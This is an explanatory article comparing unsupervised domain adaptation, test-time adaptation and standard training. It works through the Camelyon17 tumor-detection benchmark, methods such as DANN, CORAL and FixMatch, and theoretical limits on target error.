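# Does unlabeled target data help? Domain adaptation and test-time adaptation compared with standard training

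## What does it mean to adapt a model with unlabeled data?

Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a model on labeled examples from one setting, the source domain, and unlabeled examples from another, the target domain, where people will use the model. The aim is to make good predictions in the target domain. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. When they do not, accuracy usually falls, and labeling new data to restore it can be slow and expensive, but unlabeled target data often accumulates as a by-product of normal work. Several families of methods try to use this data, and *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Yoo and colleagues, 2022) reviews applications to photographs, video, text, time series and medical images.

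### A tumor detector at a new hospital

Breast cancer can spread to the lymph nodes, and pathologists look for it in stained slices of tissue under a microscope. To automate part of this work, a developer cuts scanned slides into small patches and trains a neural network to classify each patch as tumor or normal. The labels come from pathologists who outline the tumors by hand.

Camelyon17 is a public collection of such slides from five hospitals in the Netherlands. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, used three of the hospitals as the source, with about 302,000 labeled training patches. It used a fourth to choose the model's settings and the fifth as the target, because the fifth's patches looked the most different. The trained network correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from the training hospitals but only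 70.3% of patches from the fifth, where guessing would have given 50%. These two figures are the in-distribution accuracy, measured on new data from the training domains, and the out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on data from a domain outside the training set.

A gap like this could arise because the fifth hospital's slides are harder to read, rather than because the hospital changed. Koh and colleagues tested this by moving one of its ten labeled slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so a large part of the errors came from the lack of training examples from that hospital. Any two test sets may differ in difficulty in this way. In their wheat dataset, some regions grow the crop more densely, which makes individual wheat heads harder to pick out whatever the training data. The cleanest comparison is between a model trained on the source and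 one trained on the target, both tested on the target, but it requires a great many target labels.

The network in this experiment learned by empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard form of supervised training. Given n labeled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a loss ℓ that grows as the prediction f(xᵢ) gets further from the label yᵢ, the goal of ERM is to find the model f with the smallest average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). This average includes no target data. An image model usually has a backbone, which turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and a small classifier on top, which turns the features into a label. Developers often start from a backbone already trained on a large general collection of images, though Koh and colleagues trained their tumor detector from scratch.

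Hospitals differ in staining procedure, scanner hardware, surgical technique and laboratory protocol, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). These differences still affect pathology foundation models, the large networks pretrained on tissue slides that many developers now build on. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the models' features group slides by hospital more strongly than by tissue or cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarizes evidence that the hospital of origin was predictable with 93 to 99% accuracy for all but one of ten such models. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) traced this hospital information through to diagnostic predictions for whole slides.

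The loss of accuracy can still be severe. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts how a laboratory preserved a tissue sample. It was right for 89% of slides at its own hospital, but for only 56% and 50% at two others that used different makes of scanner. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), extra training against stain and scanner differences made every tested backbone more robust across hospitals, with little loss in how well the features separate the classes.

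### Three kinds of access to unlabeled data

Each hospital in Camelyon17 also contributed 90 slides that no pathologist had annotated. For *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) cut about 600,000 unlabeled patches from the target hospital's unannotated slides. That is seven times the number of labeled test patches, and none of the unlabeled patches came from the test slides.

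A developer who has no unlabeled data from the target hospital can still prepare for it through domain generalization, which means training on several source domains in the hope of learning what they have in common, then using the model unchanged on a new one. The simplest approach is plain ERM on data from three hospitals. The model can then learn how hospitals differ only from the differences among those three.

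Unsupervised domain adaptation in the strict sense adds the target's unlabeled data during training. The developer has labeled pairs (x, y) from the source and only inputs x from the target, and wants the model to make few errors on new target inputs. A method can compare the two sets, for example by measuring the distance between their features, or it can train the model on its own predicted labels for the target patches. In practice, each new hospital may need its own training run, and the source and target slides usually have to be in one place, which privacy rules may forbid.

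Sometimes the only unlabeled data comes from other domains of the same type as the target. Ecologists photograph wildlife with motion-triggered cameras, and a species classifier has to work on images from cameras installed after it was trained. The WILDS version of this task has 243 labeled source cameras and 48 target cameras. Sagawa and colleagues added 819,120 unlabeled images from 3,215 extra cameras, none of which are target cameras. A model can learn from these images how light, vegetation and camera angle vary between places. The images contain no information about any particular target camera, so their value depends on how closely the target locations resemble the extra ones. For the tumor detector, the equivalent would be slides from public archives, which hold tens of thousands from many hospitals.

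In test-time adaptation, the unlabeled data consists of the inputs that arrive once the model is in use. The developer trains the model on the source data, delivers it, and lets a program adjust it at the new hospital as each batch of slides comes in. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) stress in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* that this normally happens without the source data, and that in the online version the program processes each batch only once. The hospital therefore needs the model but not other hospitals' slides. But the program has to work from a small and perhaps unrepresentative sample, and a bad early update can harm later predictions. Koh and colleagues think test-time adaptation differs from domain adaptation only in degree, mainly in how much computation and target data each requires.

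### How source and target can differ

Whether any of this helps depends partly on what has changed. Write p(x) for the distribution of inputs, p(y) for the proportions of the classes, p(y|x) for the probability of a label given an input, and p(x|y) for the range of inputs within a class. Three types of shift recur in the experiments:

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. The target hospital stains its tissue a darker purple, so its patches have colors that were rare in training, but a cluster of tumor cells is still a tumor.
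- Label shift: p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. Half of the training patches contain tumor and only 5% of the target patches do, though tumors look the same in both places.
- Subpopulation shift: the groups within the data stay the same, but their proportions change, or the test concerns one group alone. A model learns from satellite images of several continents, most of them from the Americas, and its users then apply it mainly to Africa.

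Label shift can mislead a model even when tumors look the same as they did in training. Suppose a certain texture is four times as common in tumor patches as in normal ones. If half of all patches are tumor, a patch with that texture has an 80% chance of being tumor. If only 5% are tumor, the chance is about 17% by Bayes' rule. A model that learned from the first mix and still assumes it will flag far too many patches as tumor in the second.

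The unlabeled hospital patches show what the target hospital's slides look like, but their class proportions differ from the test set's. Koh and colleagues balanced the labeled patches in both the training and test sets so that half contain tumor. Sagawa and colleagues drew the unlabeled patches at random, so most contain no tumor, because about 95% of the tissue on a slide is normal.

Subpopulation shift differs from the hospital case because the training data already includes every group. Average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one group. Koh and colleagues report a land-use classifier that was right for 55.3% of satellite images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. Its accuracy would be about 53% on a collection with nine images from the Americas for every one from Africa, and about 44% on an even mix, with no change in the model or in the appearance of either continent.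 Many tests of subpopulation shift therefore report accuracy on the worst group instead of the average.

Real shifts seldom involve only one type of change. A new hospital may have both a different scanner and sicker patients. In another type, concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. Liu and colleagues give the example of a tomato, which counts as a fruit in one country and a vegetable in another. Unlabeled pictures of tomatoes don't show which country's rule applies, and most adaptation methods assume that the rule has not changed.

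### How to measure success

The accuracy of an adapted model means little on its own. It needs a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one is the source-only baseline: an ERM model trained on the source labels and tested on the target without adaptation. The upper one is the fully labeled ceiling, the accuracy of a model trained with target labels, which estimates what labeling the data would have achieved. Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, a collection of photographs from the United States and Asia, combine the two into a relative gain:

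relative gain = (adapted accuracy − source-only accuracy) / (ceiling − source-only accuracy) × 100%

Suppose the source-only baseline is 60%, the adapted model reaches 66% and the ceiling is 80%. Adaptation gains 6 of the 20 points between the baseline and the ceiling, so the relative gain is 6/20, or 30%. A relative gain of 0% means that adaptation did not change the score, and 100% means that it did as well as labeling the target data. The formula also works for other scores where higher is better, such as worst-group accuracy.

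The term has a second meaning in the literature. *UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) divides the improvement by the baseline and leaves out the ceiling, which gives a gain of 6/60, or 10%, in the invented case. Only the first meaning applies here.

Relative gain is unreliable when the gap between baseline and ceiling is small. If the gap is 2 points, a chance difference of 1 point becomes a relative gain of 50%. Chance differences can be much larger. In the tumor experiment of Koh and colleagues, accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. Relative gain also can't be calculated without a ceiling. Nobody outlined the tumors on the 90 extra slides per hospital, so Sagawa and colleagues could not train a fully labeled model for that dataset, and its results have to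 be read as plain differences in accuracy.

Relative gain can also be negative, when adaptation leaves a model worse on the target than the source-only baseline. This is called negative transfer. In GeoNet, a model trained on American photographs correctly identified the type of place in 36.27% of Asian ones. The best of eight adaptation methods, all with access to unlabeled Asian photographs, reached 34.68%. The ceiling was 49.63%, so the relative gain was about −12%. A hospital in the same position could not easily notice the drop, because measuring accuracy directly requires target labels, which it lacks.

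Without target labels, it is also hard to choose settings such as the learning rate or the strength of an adaptation penalty. The WILDS benchmark uses labeled data for this from a validation domain that is neither source nor target, which in the tumor task is the fourth hospital. The choice of validation data affects ordinary training too. When Koh and colleagues chose the ERM settings by accuracy at the fourth hospital, the model scored 70.3% at the fifth, compared with 65.8% when they used held-out patches from the training hospitals.

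The accuracy of the source-only baseline therefore depends on how it is trained, and a carelessly trained baseline can make an adapted model look good. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, augmentation, which randomly alters training images in ways that should not affect their labels, raised ERM's accuracy at the fifth hospital from 70.8% to 82.0% without any unlabeled slides. An adapted model with 78% accuracy would beat ERM without augmentation but lose to ERM with it. A fair test of whether unlabeled data improves predictions on the target uses the same labeled data, backbone and augmentation for both models and tunes them with equal care, so that only the use of unlabeled data differs.

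## How do the main training-time methods use unlabeled target data?

Most training-time adaptation methods keep the ERM loss on labeled source data and add a second term that depends on the unlabeled target data:

total loss = source loss + λ × unlabeled term

The developer chooses λ, the weight on the term computed on unlabeled data. At λ = 0, the method reduces to ERM. In domain-invariant methods, this term penalizes differences between source and target features. In self-training, it measures how well the model fits its own predicted labels. Self-supervised pretraining uses the unlabeled data in a separate, earlier stage.

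### DANN and the gradient reversal layer

A tumor detector's features often differ by hospital, so a classifier trained only on source features may perform poorly on feature values that are common only at the target hospital. Domain-invariant methods train the backbone to give both hospitals' patches similar features, so that a classifier trained on source labels might work for both.

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, do this with a second small network, the domain classifier. It takes the features of a patch and predicts whether the patch came from the source or the target. Training it requires no tumor labels, because the developer always knows which hospital supplied a patch. The full system, a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), has three sets of parameters: θ_f for the backbone, θ_y for the label classifier and θ_d for the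 domain classifier. Its objective is

E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ L_d(θ_f, θ_d)

Here L_y is the average classification loss on the labeled source patches, and L_d is the domain classifier's average loss on source patches plus its average loss on target patches. Training is a minimax game in which the backbone and label classifier minimize E while the domain classifier maximizes it. Because L_d has a minus sign in E, the domain classifier maximizes E by becoming more accurate. The backbone minimizes E by keeping the source loss low and the domain classifier's loss high.

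Suppose one set of features gives a source loss of 0.30 and lets the domain classifier assign 90% probability to the correct hospital for every patch. The domain loss is then −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 for each hospital, or 0.21 in total. Another set of features has a source loss of 0.40 but leaves the domain classifier at 50%, so the domain loss is 2 × 0.693 ≈ 1.39. With λ = 1, E is 0.09 for the first set and −0.99 for the second, so training favors the second, although it is worse on the labeled data. With λ = 0.05, E is about 0.29 for the first and 0.33 for the second, so training favors the first. λ therefore controls how much source accuracy the method gives up to make the features similar across hospitals.

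One training step goes as follows:

1. The program passes a batch of labeled source patches and a batch of unlabeled target patches through the backbone.
2. It computes L_y from the source batch and L_d from both batches.
3. It updates the label classifier to lower L_y and the domain classifier to lower L_d.
4. It updates the backbone to lower L_y and raise L_d.

Standard training software lowers one loss for all parameters, but step 4 has to raise part of that loss. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) solved this problem with a gradient reversal layer between the backbone and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features forward unchanged, and on the way back it multiplies by −λ the gradient, which determines how each parameter changes.

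For example, suppose that slightly increasing one backbone weight would raise the source loss at a rate of 0.2 and lower the domain loss at a rate of 0.5. Ordinary training on the sum of the two losses would increase the weight, since the sum falls at a rate of 0.3, and this would make the hospitals easier to tell apart. With the reversal layer and λ = 1, the gradient is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so training decreases the weight. This lowers the source loss and makes the hospitals harder to tell apart. After training, the developer discards the domain classifier and keeps the backbone and the label classifier.

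Ganin and colleagues illustrated DANN with 300 labeled source points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class, and 300 unlabeled target points from the same kind of crescents rotated by 35 degrees. A small network trained only on the source points separated their classes well but misclassified some target points. DANN, with the same architecture, classified every point in both sets correctly. This is a favorable case because the classes keep their shapes and proportions and only the angle changes.

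### CDAN: adding the predicted class

DANN's domain classifier receives the features but no class information, so its accuracy could fall to 50% even if the target's tumor patches had the same features as the source's normal patches. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with the conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN), whose domain classifier receives every feature multiplied by every predicted class probability. If a patch has the features (2, 3) and the label classifier gives tumor 0.9 and normal 0.1, the domain classifier receives (1.8, 2.7) for tumor and (0.2, 0.3) for normal. It can therefore detect when the source and target differ within one class. The adversarial training is otherwise the same as in DANN.

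The multiplication can produce a very long input. For example, 1,000 features and 31 classes give 31,000 numbers. When the input would exceed 4,096 numbers, Long and colleagues compress the features and predictions with fixed random matrices before combining them. A variant called CDAN+E gives more weight to examples with confident predictions, using the weight 1 + e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. The weight is 2 for a fully certain prediction and 1.5 for an even split between two classes.

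Theory does not clearly explain why CDAN should beat DANN. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that the two objectives are equal if the same label classifier serves both domains and the domain classifier can represent any function. The predictions are computed from the features, so a flexible enough domain classifier could compute them itself. Any advantage must then come from how real, limited networks train. CDAN is still used beyond images, for example in *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026), which applies it to sound recordings from different devices.

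### CORAL: matching means and covariances

Correlation alignment (CORAL) has no second network to train. It compares summary statistics of the features directly. For a batch from each domain, the program computes the mean of every feature and the covariance matrix, a table that records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The version that Sagawa and colleagues tested adds this penalty to the source loss:

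penalty = ‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + ‖C_S − C_T‖²_F

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the source means μ_S and the target means μ_T. The second is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries of the covariance matrices C_S and C_T. For example, suppose two features have means (5, 3), variances (4, 2) and covariance 1 in the source, and means (6, 3), variances (1, 2) and covariance 0 in the target. The first term is 1² + 0² = 1. The second is 3² + 0² + 1² + 1² = 11, where 1² appears twice because each matrix contains the covariance twice. The penalty is 1 + 11 = 12.

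*Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) penalizes only the difference between the source and target covariances and divides the result by 4d², where d is the number of features. In this example, that gives 11/16, or about 0.69.

Sun and Saenko point out that a network trained on the penalty alone could reduce it to zero by giving every input the same features, which would leave nothing to classify with. The source loss prevents this. They chose λ so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training. For a shift from Amazon product photographs to webcam pictures, they also measured the distance between the covariances when training without the penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning increased this distance to at least 100 times its value with the penalty.

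Two distributions can differ even when their means and covariances match. A feature that is −1 half the time and 1 the other half has the same mean and variance as one that follows a standard normal distribution. CORAL would find no difference between them, while DANN's domain classifier could learn to tell them apart. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges this limit but reports that the method works fairly well in practice.

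### Self-training: Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student

In self-training, the model predicts labels for the target patches and then trains on these pseudo-labels as if a pathologist had supplied them. This doesn't require the features of the two domains to match. The three self-training algorithms here come from semi-supervised learning, where labels are scarce but the labeled and unlabeled examples usually come from the same distribution. In domain adaptation, the model has to produce pseudo-labels for a target domain where it is already less accurate.

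Pseudo-labeling trains a model on its own predictions. Suppose the model gives a patch an 80% probability of being tumor. The pseudo-label is then "tumor", so the loss is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22, and training pushes the probability toward 100%. Predictions for similar patches move in the same direction. Over many patches, the class boundary shifts away from regions where patches are dense. This improves accuracy if each dense cluster belongs to one class and sparse regions separate the clusters. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) lists both conditions among the standard assumptions of semi-supervised learning.

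Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, introduced the simplest version for deep networks. The method recomputes the pseudo-labels each time the model is updated. Many of them are wrong early in training, so the weight of the unlabeled loss starts at zero and rises gradually. On handwritten digits with 600 labeled examples, the method reduced test error from 8.57% to 5.03%, though the labeled and unlabeled digits came from the same collection. Lee used every unlabeled example, but later implementations, including that of Sagawa and colleagues, ignore any example whose highest class probability falls below a confidence threshold.

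Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, also refresh the labels in every batch, but use two altered copies of each unlabeled image. The weak copy is only flipped or shifted slightly. The strong copy has heavy random distortions, for example in color, and a blanked-out area. The model's prediction on the weak copy supplies the label, and the loss applies to its prediction on the strong copy:

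unlabeled loss = (1/m) Σ 1[max qⱼ ≥ τ] × (−ln pⱼ(ŷⱼ))

For each of the m unlabeled images in the batch, qⱼ is the set of class probabilities on the weak copy, ŷⱼ is the most likely class, and pⱼ(ŷⱼ) is the probability of that class on the strong copy. The bracket equals 1 if the model's confidence on the weak copy reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Sohn and colleagues set τ to 0.95 in most experiments. If the model assigns tumor a probability of 97% on the weak copy and 60% on the strong one, the image's loss is −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.51. If it assigns only 80% on the weak copy, the image contributes nothing. Few images pass the threshold early in training and more do later, so the unlabeled loss grows without a schedule to increase its weight.

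The second copy greatly reduced error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 250 labels, FixMatch had an error of about 5%, compared with about 50% for Pseudo-Label. Newer methods have improved only slightly on FixMatch in this test. In a comparison by Kage and colleagues with 4,000 labels, FixMatch reaches 95.74% accuracy and the best newer method, from 2025, reaches 96.88%. These tests again have no shift. FixMatch also depends on augmentations that don't change the label, which are easier to find for photographs than for other data.

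Noisy Student refreshes its labels far less often. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, first train a teacher model on the labeled images until it stops improving. The teacher then labels the unlabeled images without augmenting them, and these labels stay fixed while a student model of the same size or larger trains on the real and predicted labels together. The student trains with strong augmentation and with parts of the network switched off at random. It then becomes the next teacher and relabels the images. Their best model came from three such rounds.

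Xie and colleagues train the teacher separately because a model that labels data from the start of its own training makes inaccurate, low-confidence predictions at first, and learning to match them can hold it back. A trained teacher avoids this, although its mistakes then last for a whole round. With 300 million unlabeled images, their largest network's accuracy rose from 85.5% to 88.4% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and from 49.6% to 83.7% on a separate set of especially difficult photographs. The unlabeled images were a general collection and did not come from the domain of the difficult photographs.

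Xie and colleagues also dropped images on which the teacher had low confidence. They balanced the number of images per class because ImageNet's classes are about equally common. This balancing would poorly suit the target hospital's unlabeled patches, most of which contain no tumor. Sagawa and colleagues used a simpler version of the method, with two rounds and no confidence threshold.

### A worked example of self-training

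Suppose a detector uses only the darkness of a patch, and tumor patches are darker. The target hospital has seven unlabeled patches. Five are normal, with darkness 0, 9, 13, 14 and 14, and two are tumor, with darkness 20 and 24. The detector predicts tumor above a boundary and normal below it, and is confident about a patch at least 2 units from the boundary. In each round, it labels the confident patches, then moves the boundary to the midpoint between the average darkness of those it labeled normal and the average darkness of those it labeled tumor. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses the source patches only at the start.

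In the first case, the source hospital's slides were slightly darker than the target's, and the boundary starts at 21. The model misclassifies one of the seven patches, the tumor at 20, but that patch is only 1 unit from the boundary, so it receives no pseudo-label. The other six patches receive correct pseudo-labels. The patches labeled "normal" average 10 and the only one labeled "tumor" is at 24, so the boundary moves to 17. All seven patches are now on the correct side and far enough from the boundary to receive pseudo-labels. The averages become 10 and 22, and the boundary moves to 16 and stays there.

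In the second case, the source slides were much paler, and the boundary starts at 10. The model now misclassifies the normal patches at 13, 14 and 14 as tumor. They are 3 or 4 units from the boundary, so all three errors pass the threshold. The patch at 9 is on the correct side but too close to the boundary to receive a label. The confident "tumor" patches are at 13, 14, 14, 20 and 24, with an average of 17, and the only confident "normal" patch is at 0. The boundary therefore moves to 8.5, so the patch at 9 is now misclassified too. Accuracy falls from four out of seven to three out of seven.

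Another round does not help, because the same six patches receive the same labels and the boundary stays at 8.5. The three original errors are now 4.5 or 5.5 units from the boundary, so the model is more confident in them than before. The two cases differed only in the starting boundary. Real methods usually keep the labeled source data in the loss, which limits how far the boundary can drift but can't correct a starting boundary that is wrong for the target.

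### What each family assumes and needs

The third family, self-supervised pretraining, trains the backbone on unlabeled data with a task such as predicting hidden words or recognizing that two altered images come from the same original. The developer then adds a new classifier and trains the model on labeled source data as usual. This method doesn't use pseudo-labels for the final task or explicitly force source and target features to match.

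The data type limits which methods a developer can use. DANN and CORAL need only feature vectors, so Sagawa and colleagues could run them on images, text and molecules. Neither is easy to apply to object detection, where the model must mark several objects in one image. Augmentation is also a problem in object detection, because cropping a photograph of a wheat field can remove wheat heads that the model should find. Pseudo-labels suit classification best, because a model that predicts a quantity, such as the wealth of an area, has no most likely class to use as a label.

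| Family | Main assumption | Extra settings | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-invariant methods (DANN, CDAN, CORAL) | When source and target features look alike, the same classes line up | Penalty weight λ; for DANN and CDAN, also the design and learning rate of the domain classifier | Images, text and molecules; difficult for object detection |
| Self-training (Pseudo-Label, FixMatch, Noisy Student) | Confident target predictions are mostly right, and classes form separate clusters | Depending on the method: confidence threshold, weight of the unlabeled loss, augmentations, number of rounds | Mainly classification; FixMatch needs augmentations that preserve labels, and Noisy Student normally uses them |
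| Self-supervised pretraining | Features learned without labels are also useful for the final task | Pretraining task and length; augmentations or the share of hidden words | Mainly images and text |

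## When should unlabeled target data help in theory, and when can it mislead?

Theorists have worked out what follows from the assumptions behind domain-invariant methods and self-training, and what can go wrong when those assumptions fail. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves the best-known result, an upper bound on target error.

### An upper limit on target error

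Let H be the set of classifiers that a training method can choose from, such as all possible boundaries for a tumor detector that uses only the darkness of a patch. For every classifier h in H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d_HΔH + λ*

The full version has a further term for sampling error, which shrinks as the unlabeled samples grow. The three main terms are:

- Source error: the share of source inputs that h misclassifies.
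- ½ d_HΔH, half the HΔH divergence: any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. This term is the largest difference between the two shares over all pairs in H. Suppose 5% of source patches and 40% of target patches have a darkness between 10 and 16. Detectors with boundaries at 10 and 16 disagree on exactly these patches, so the term is at least 0.35.
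- λ*, the joint error: the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. It has nothing to do with the penalty weight λ in DANN and CORAL.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ*. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is wrong there too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

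Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence without class labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it misclassifies a fraction e of an equal mix of the two, the estimate of half the divergence is 1 − 2e. This is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 0.8 if it is right 90% of the time. The true value can be higher, because the HΔH divergence involves a richer set of classifiers and training may not find the best one.

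This bound gave a rationale for feature alignment. DANN's domain classifier estimates the divergence, and the backbone is trained to jointly lower the bound's first two terms, the source error and half the divergence. For example, if the source error is 5%, λ* is 4%, and alignment cuts the half-divergence term from 0.6 to 0.1, the bound on target error falls from 69% to 19%.

The bound on target error is often too loose to be a useful estimate. Ben-David and colleagues classified product reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target. When the source was book or DVD reviews, the distance term alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. More distant sources did give higher target error, which is consistent with the bound.

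λ* is a deeper problem, because it includes the error of h* on the target and nobody can measure that without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that a developer with enough labels to estimate it would not need to adapt a source classifier in the first place. They judged λ* negligible for product reviews and left it out of their calculations. Liu and colleagues do the same with the corresponding term of a similar bound, which leaves the divergence as the quantity to minimize. This may be reasonable for raw images, which people label by much the same rule everywhere. But DANN works on features, and a change in the features can change λ*.

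### Perfect alignment with every target label wrong

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed an example in which each input is a single number:

- Source inputs are uniform on (−1, 0). The label is 1 above −1/2 and 0 below.
- Target inputs are uniform on (1, 2). The label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 above.

A classifier that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 labels every input in both domains correctly, so λ* is 0. If the backbone adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features become uniform on (0, 1), and no domain classifier can do better than chance.

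But the labels are now opposite. The source input −0.2 has feature 0.8 and label 1, while the target input 1.8 has feature 0.8 and label 0. The same conflict occurs at every other feature value, so any prediction a classifier makes from the feature is wrong in exactly one of the two domains, and source error plus target error is always 1. Training on source labels brings the source error to 0 and therefore the target error to 1. The bound still holds, but λ* has risen from 0 to 1, so the bound no longer rules out any target error.

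A different backbone could treat the source the same way and turn each target input x into 2 − x. The target features are also uniform on (0, 1), but now the label is 1 above 1/2 in both domains, so a classifier with no source error has no target error either. The two backbones have the same source loss and domain loss, so DANN's objective doesn't favor the one that works.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Distributional Matching Based Domain Adaptation*, prove a general version for domains that don't overlap, which they consider the usual case for images. Any wrong pairing of source classes with target classes can result from some perfect alignment. Assuming covariate shift, meaning that equal inputs have equal labels in both domains, doesn't prevent this. As Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) point out in *Connect, Not Collapse*, that assumption holds trivially when no input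 occurs in both domains.

Real backbones don't learn arbitrary maps. They tend to give similar images similar features, which may favor the right pairing, as in the crescent example, where DANN classified every point correctly. So alignment can work, but a low source loss and a domain classifier that can't separate source from target are not evidence that it has.

### The limit set by class proportions

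A change in class proportions causes errors even if the alignment pairs the classes as well as it can. Suppose tumor makes up a share p_S of source patches and p_T of target patches, and the two sets of features have exactly the same distribution. Any classifier that uses these features must then predict tumor for the same share q of patches in both domains. If it predicts tumor for a share q when the true share is p, it misclassifies at least |q − p| of the patches. Therefore

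source error + target error ≥ |q − p_S| + |q − p_T| ≥ |p_S − p_T|

If the source is 50% tumor and the target is 90% tumor, an aligned model's source and target errors add up to at least 0.4. An aligned model with no source error can therefore reach at most 60% accuracy on the target, even if an unaligned model could have been perfect on both. Li and colleagues give a milder example, in which the source is half vehicles and half people, the target is 70% vehicles, and target accuracy can be at most 80%.

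The limit matters for the tumor data in WILDS, where the tumor share is 50% in the labeled source patches and about 5% in the unlabeled target patches. A method that aligned the two sets perfectly and made no source errors would misclassify at least 45% of the unlabeled patches. The balanced test set would not correct this, because the problem arises during training.

Zhao and colleagues prove a limit that also covers partial alignment:

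source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²

Here d_JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the source and target distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The inequality applies when the class proportions differ at least as much as the features do. When the features are perfectly aligned and the two domains are 50% and 90% tumor, it gives a limit of only about 0.07, far weaker than the 0.4 from the direct argument. It is useful because it shows that the limit loosens as the features are allowed to differ more between domains.

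In the same 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on three collections of digit images with different class proportions. In all four source-target pairs, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits the theory, though matching the wrong classes to each other could cause a similar decline. Li and colleagues also found in 2020 that alignment works less well when class proportions change.

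One remedy is to correct for class proportions before comparing the domains. Li, Murias and colleagues (2019), in *On Target Shift in Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, give the example of a source with 10% ones and 90% zeros and a target with the reverse. Anyone who knows the digit can then guess the domain with 90% accuracy, so a DANN that pushes its domain classifier's accuracy down to 50% has to destroy information about the digits. Their method estimates the target's class proportions from the features and reweights the source examples to match.

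For example, suppose a feature averages 2 over normal source patches, 6 over tumor source patches, and 2.2 over all target patches. A tumor share of 5% in the target would explain this average, since 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 = 2.2. If half of the source patches contain tumor, the domain classifier should give each tumor patch a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each normal patch a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

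The estimate is right only if each class has the same features in both domains, which the alignment has not yet achieved. It can also fail when the mix within a class changes. Li, Wang and colleagues describe a source where half the vehicles are motorcycles and a target where 90% are. Using the correct proportions of vehicles and people would not fix that mismatch.

### What no algorithm can do without further assumptions

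The failures so far concern feature alignment, but some limits apply to every algorithm that has only labeled source data and unlabeled target data. In the example of Zhao and colleagues, a second target could have the same inputs but all labels reversed. An algorithm would receive the same training data for either target and so produce the same classifier. Its error rates on the two targets would add up to 1, so it would be wrong at least half the time on one of them.

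Even if we assume that a simple classifier works in both domains, for instance one that predicts 1 inside a single interval, the unlabeled target data may not determine the target labels. The assumption excludes the reversed labels, which would need two separate intervals, but the source labels only fix the left end of the interval, at −1/2. The right end could be at 1.1 or 1.9 as easily as at 1.5, and the unlabeled target inputs would look the same in each case. If the right end is at 1.9, a classifier that puts it at 1.1 is wrong on 80% of target inputs.

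*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) considers two assumptions that correspond to terms in the earlier bound, a small distance between the unlabeled distributions and a classifier with low error in both domains. It shows that neither is enough to guarantee success without the other, even under covariate shift. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that the existence of an ideal domain-invariant representation does not guarantee success for any method. The interval example shows why, since a good solution can exist without anything in the data to identify it.

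Even when assumptions are strong enough to make adaptation possible, adaptation may take too much data. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the required number of source and target examples can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This holds even if the learner knows that some classifier in a small set is perfect on the target.

The same paper also proves that unlabeled target data can help in certain settings. Most of the necessary examples can then be unlabeled ones from the target, and the number of source labels needed drops to what ordinary supervised learning requires. The total amount of data is still large.

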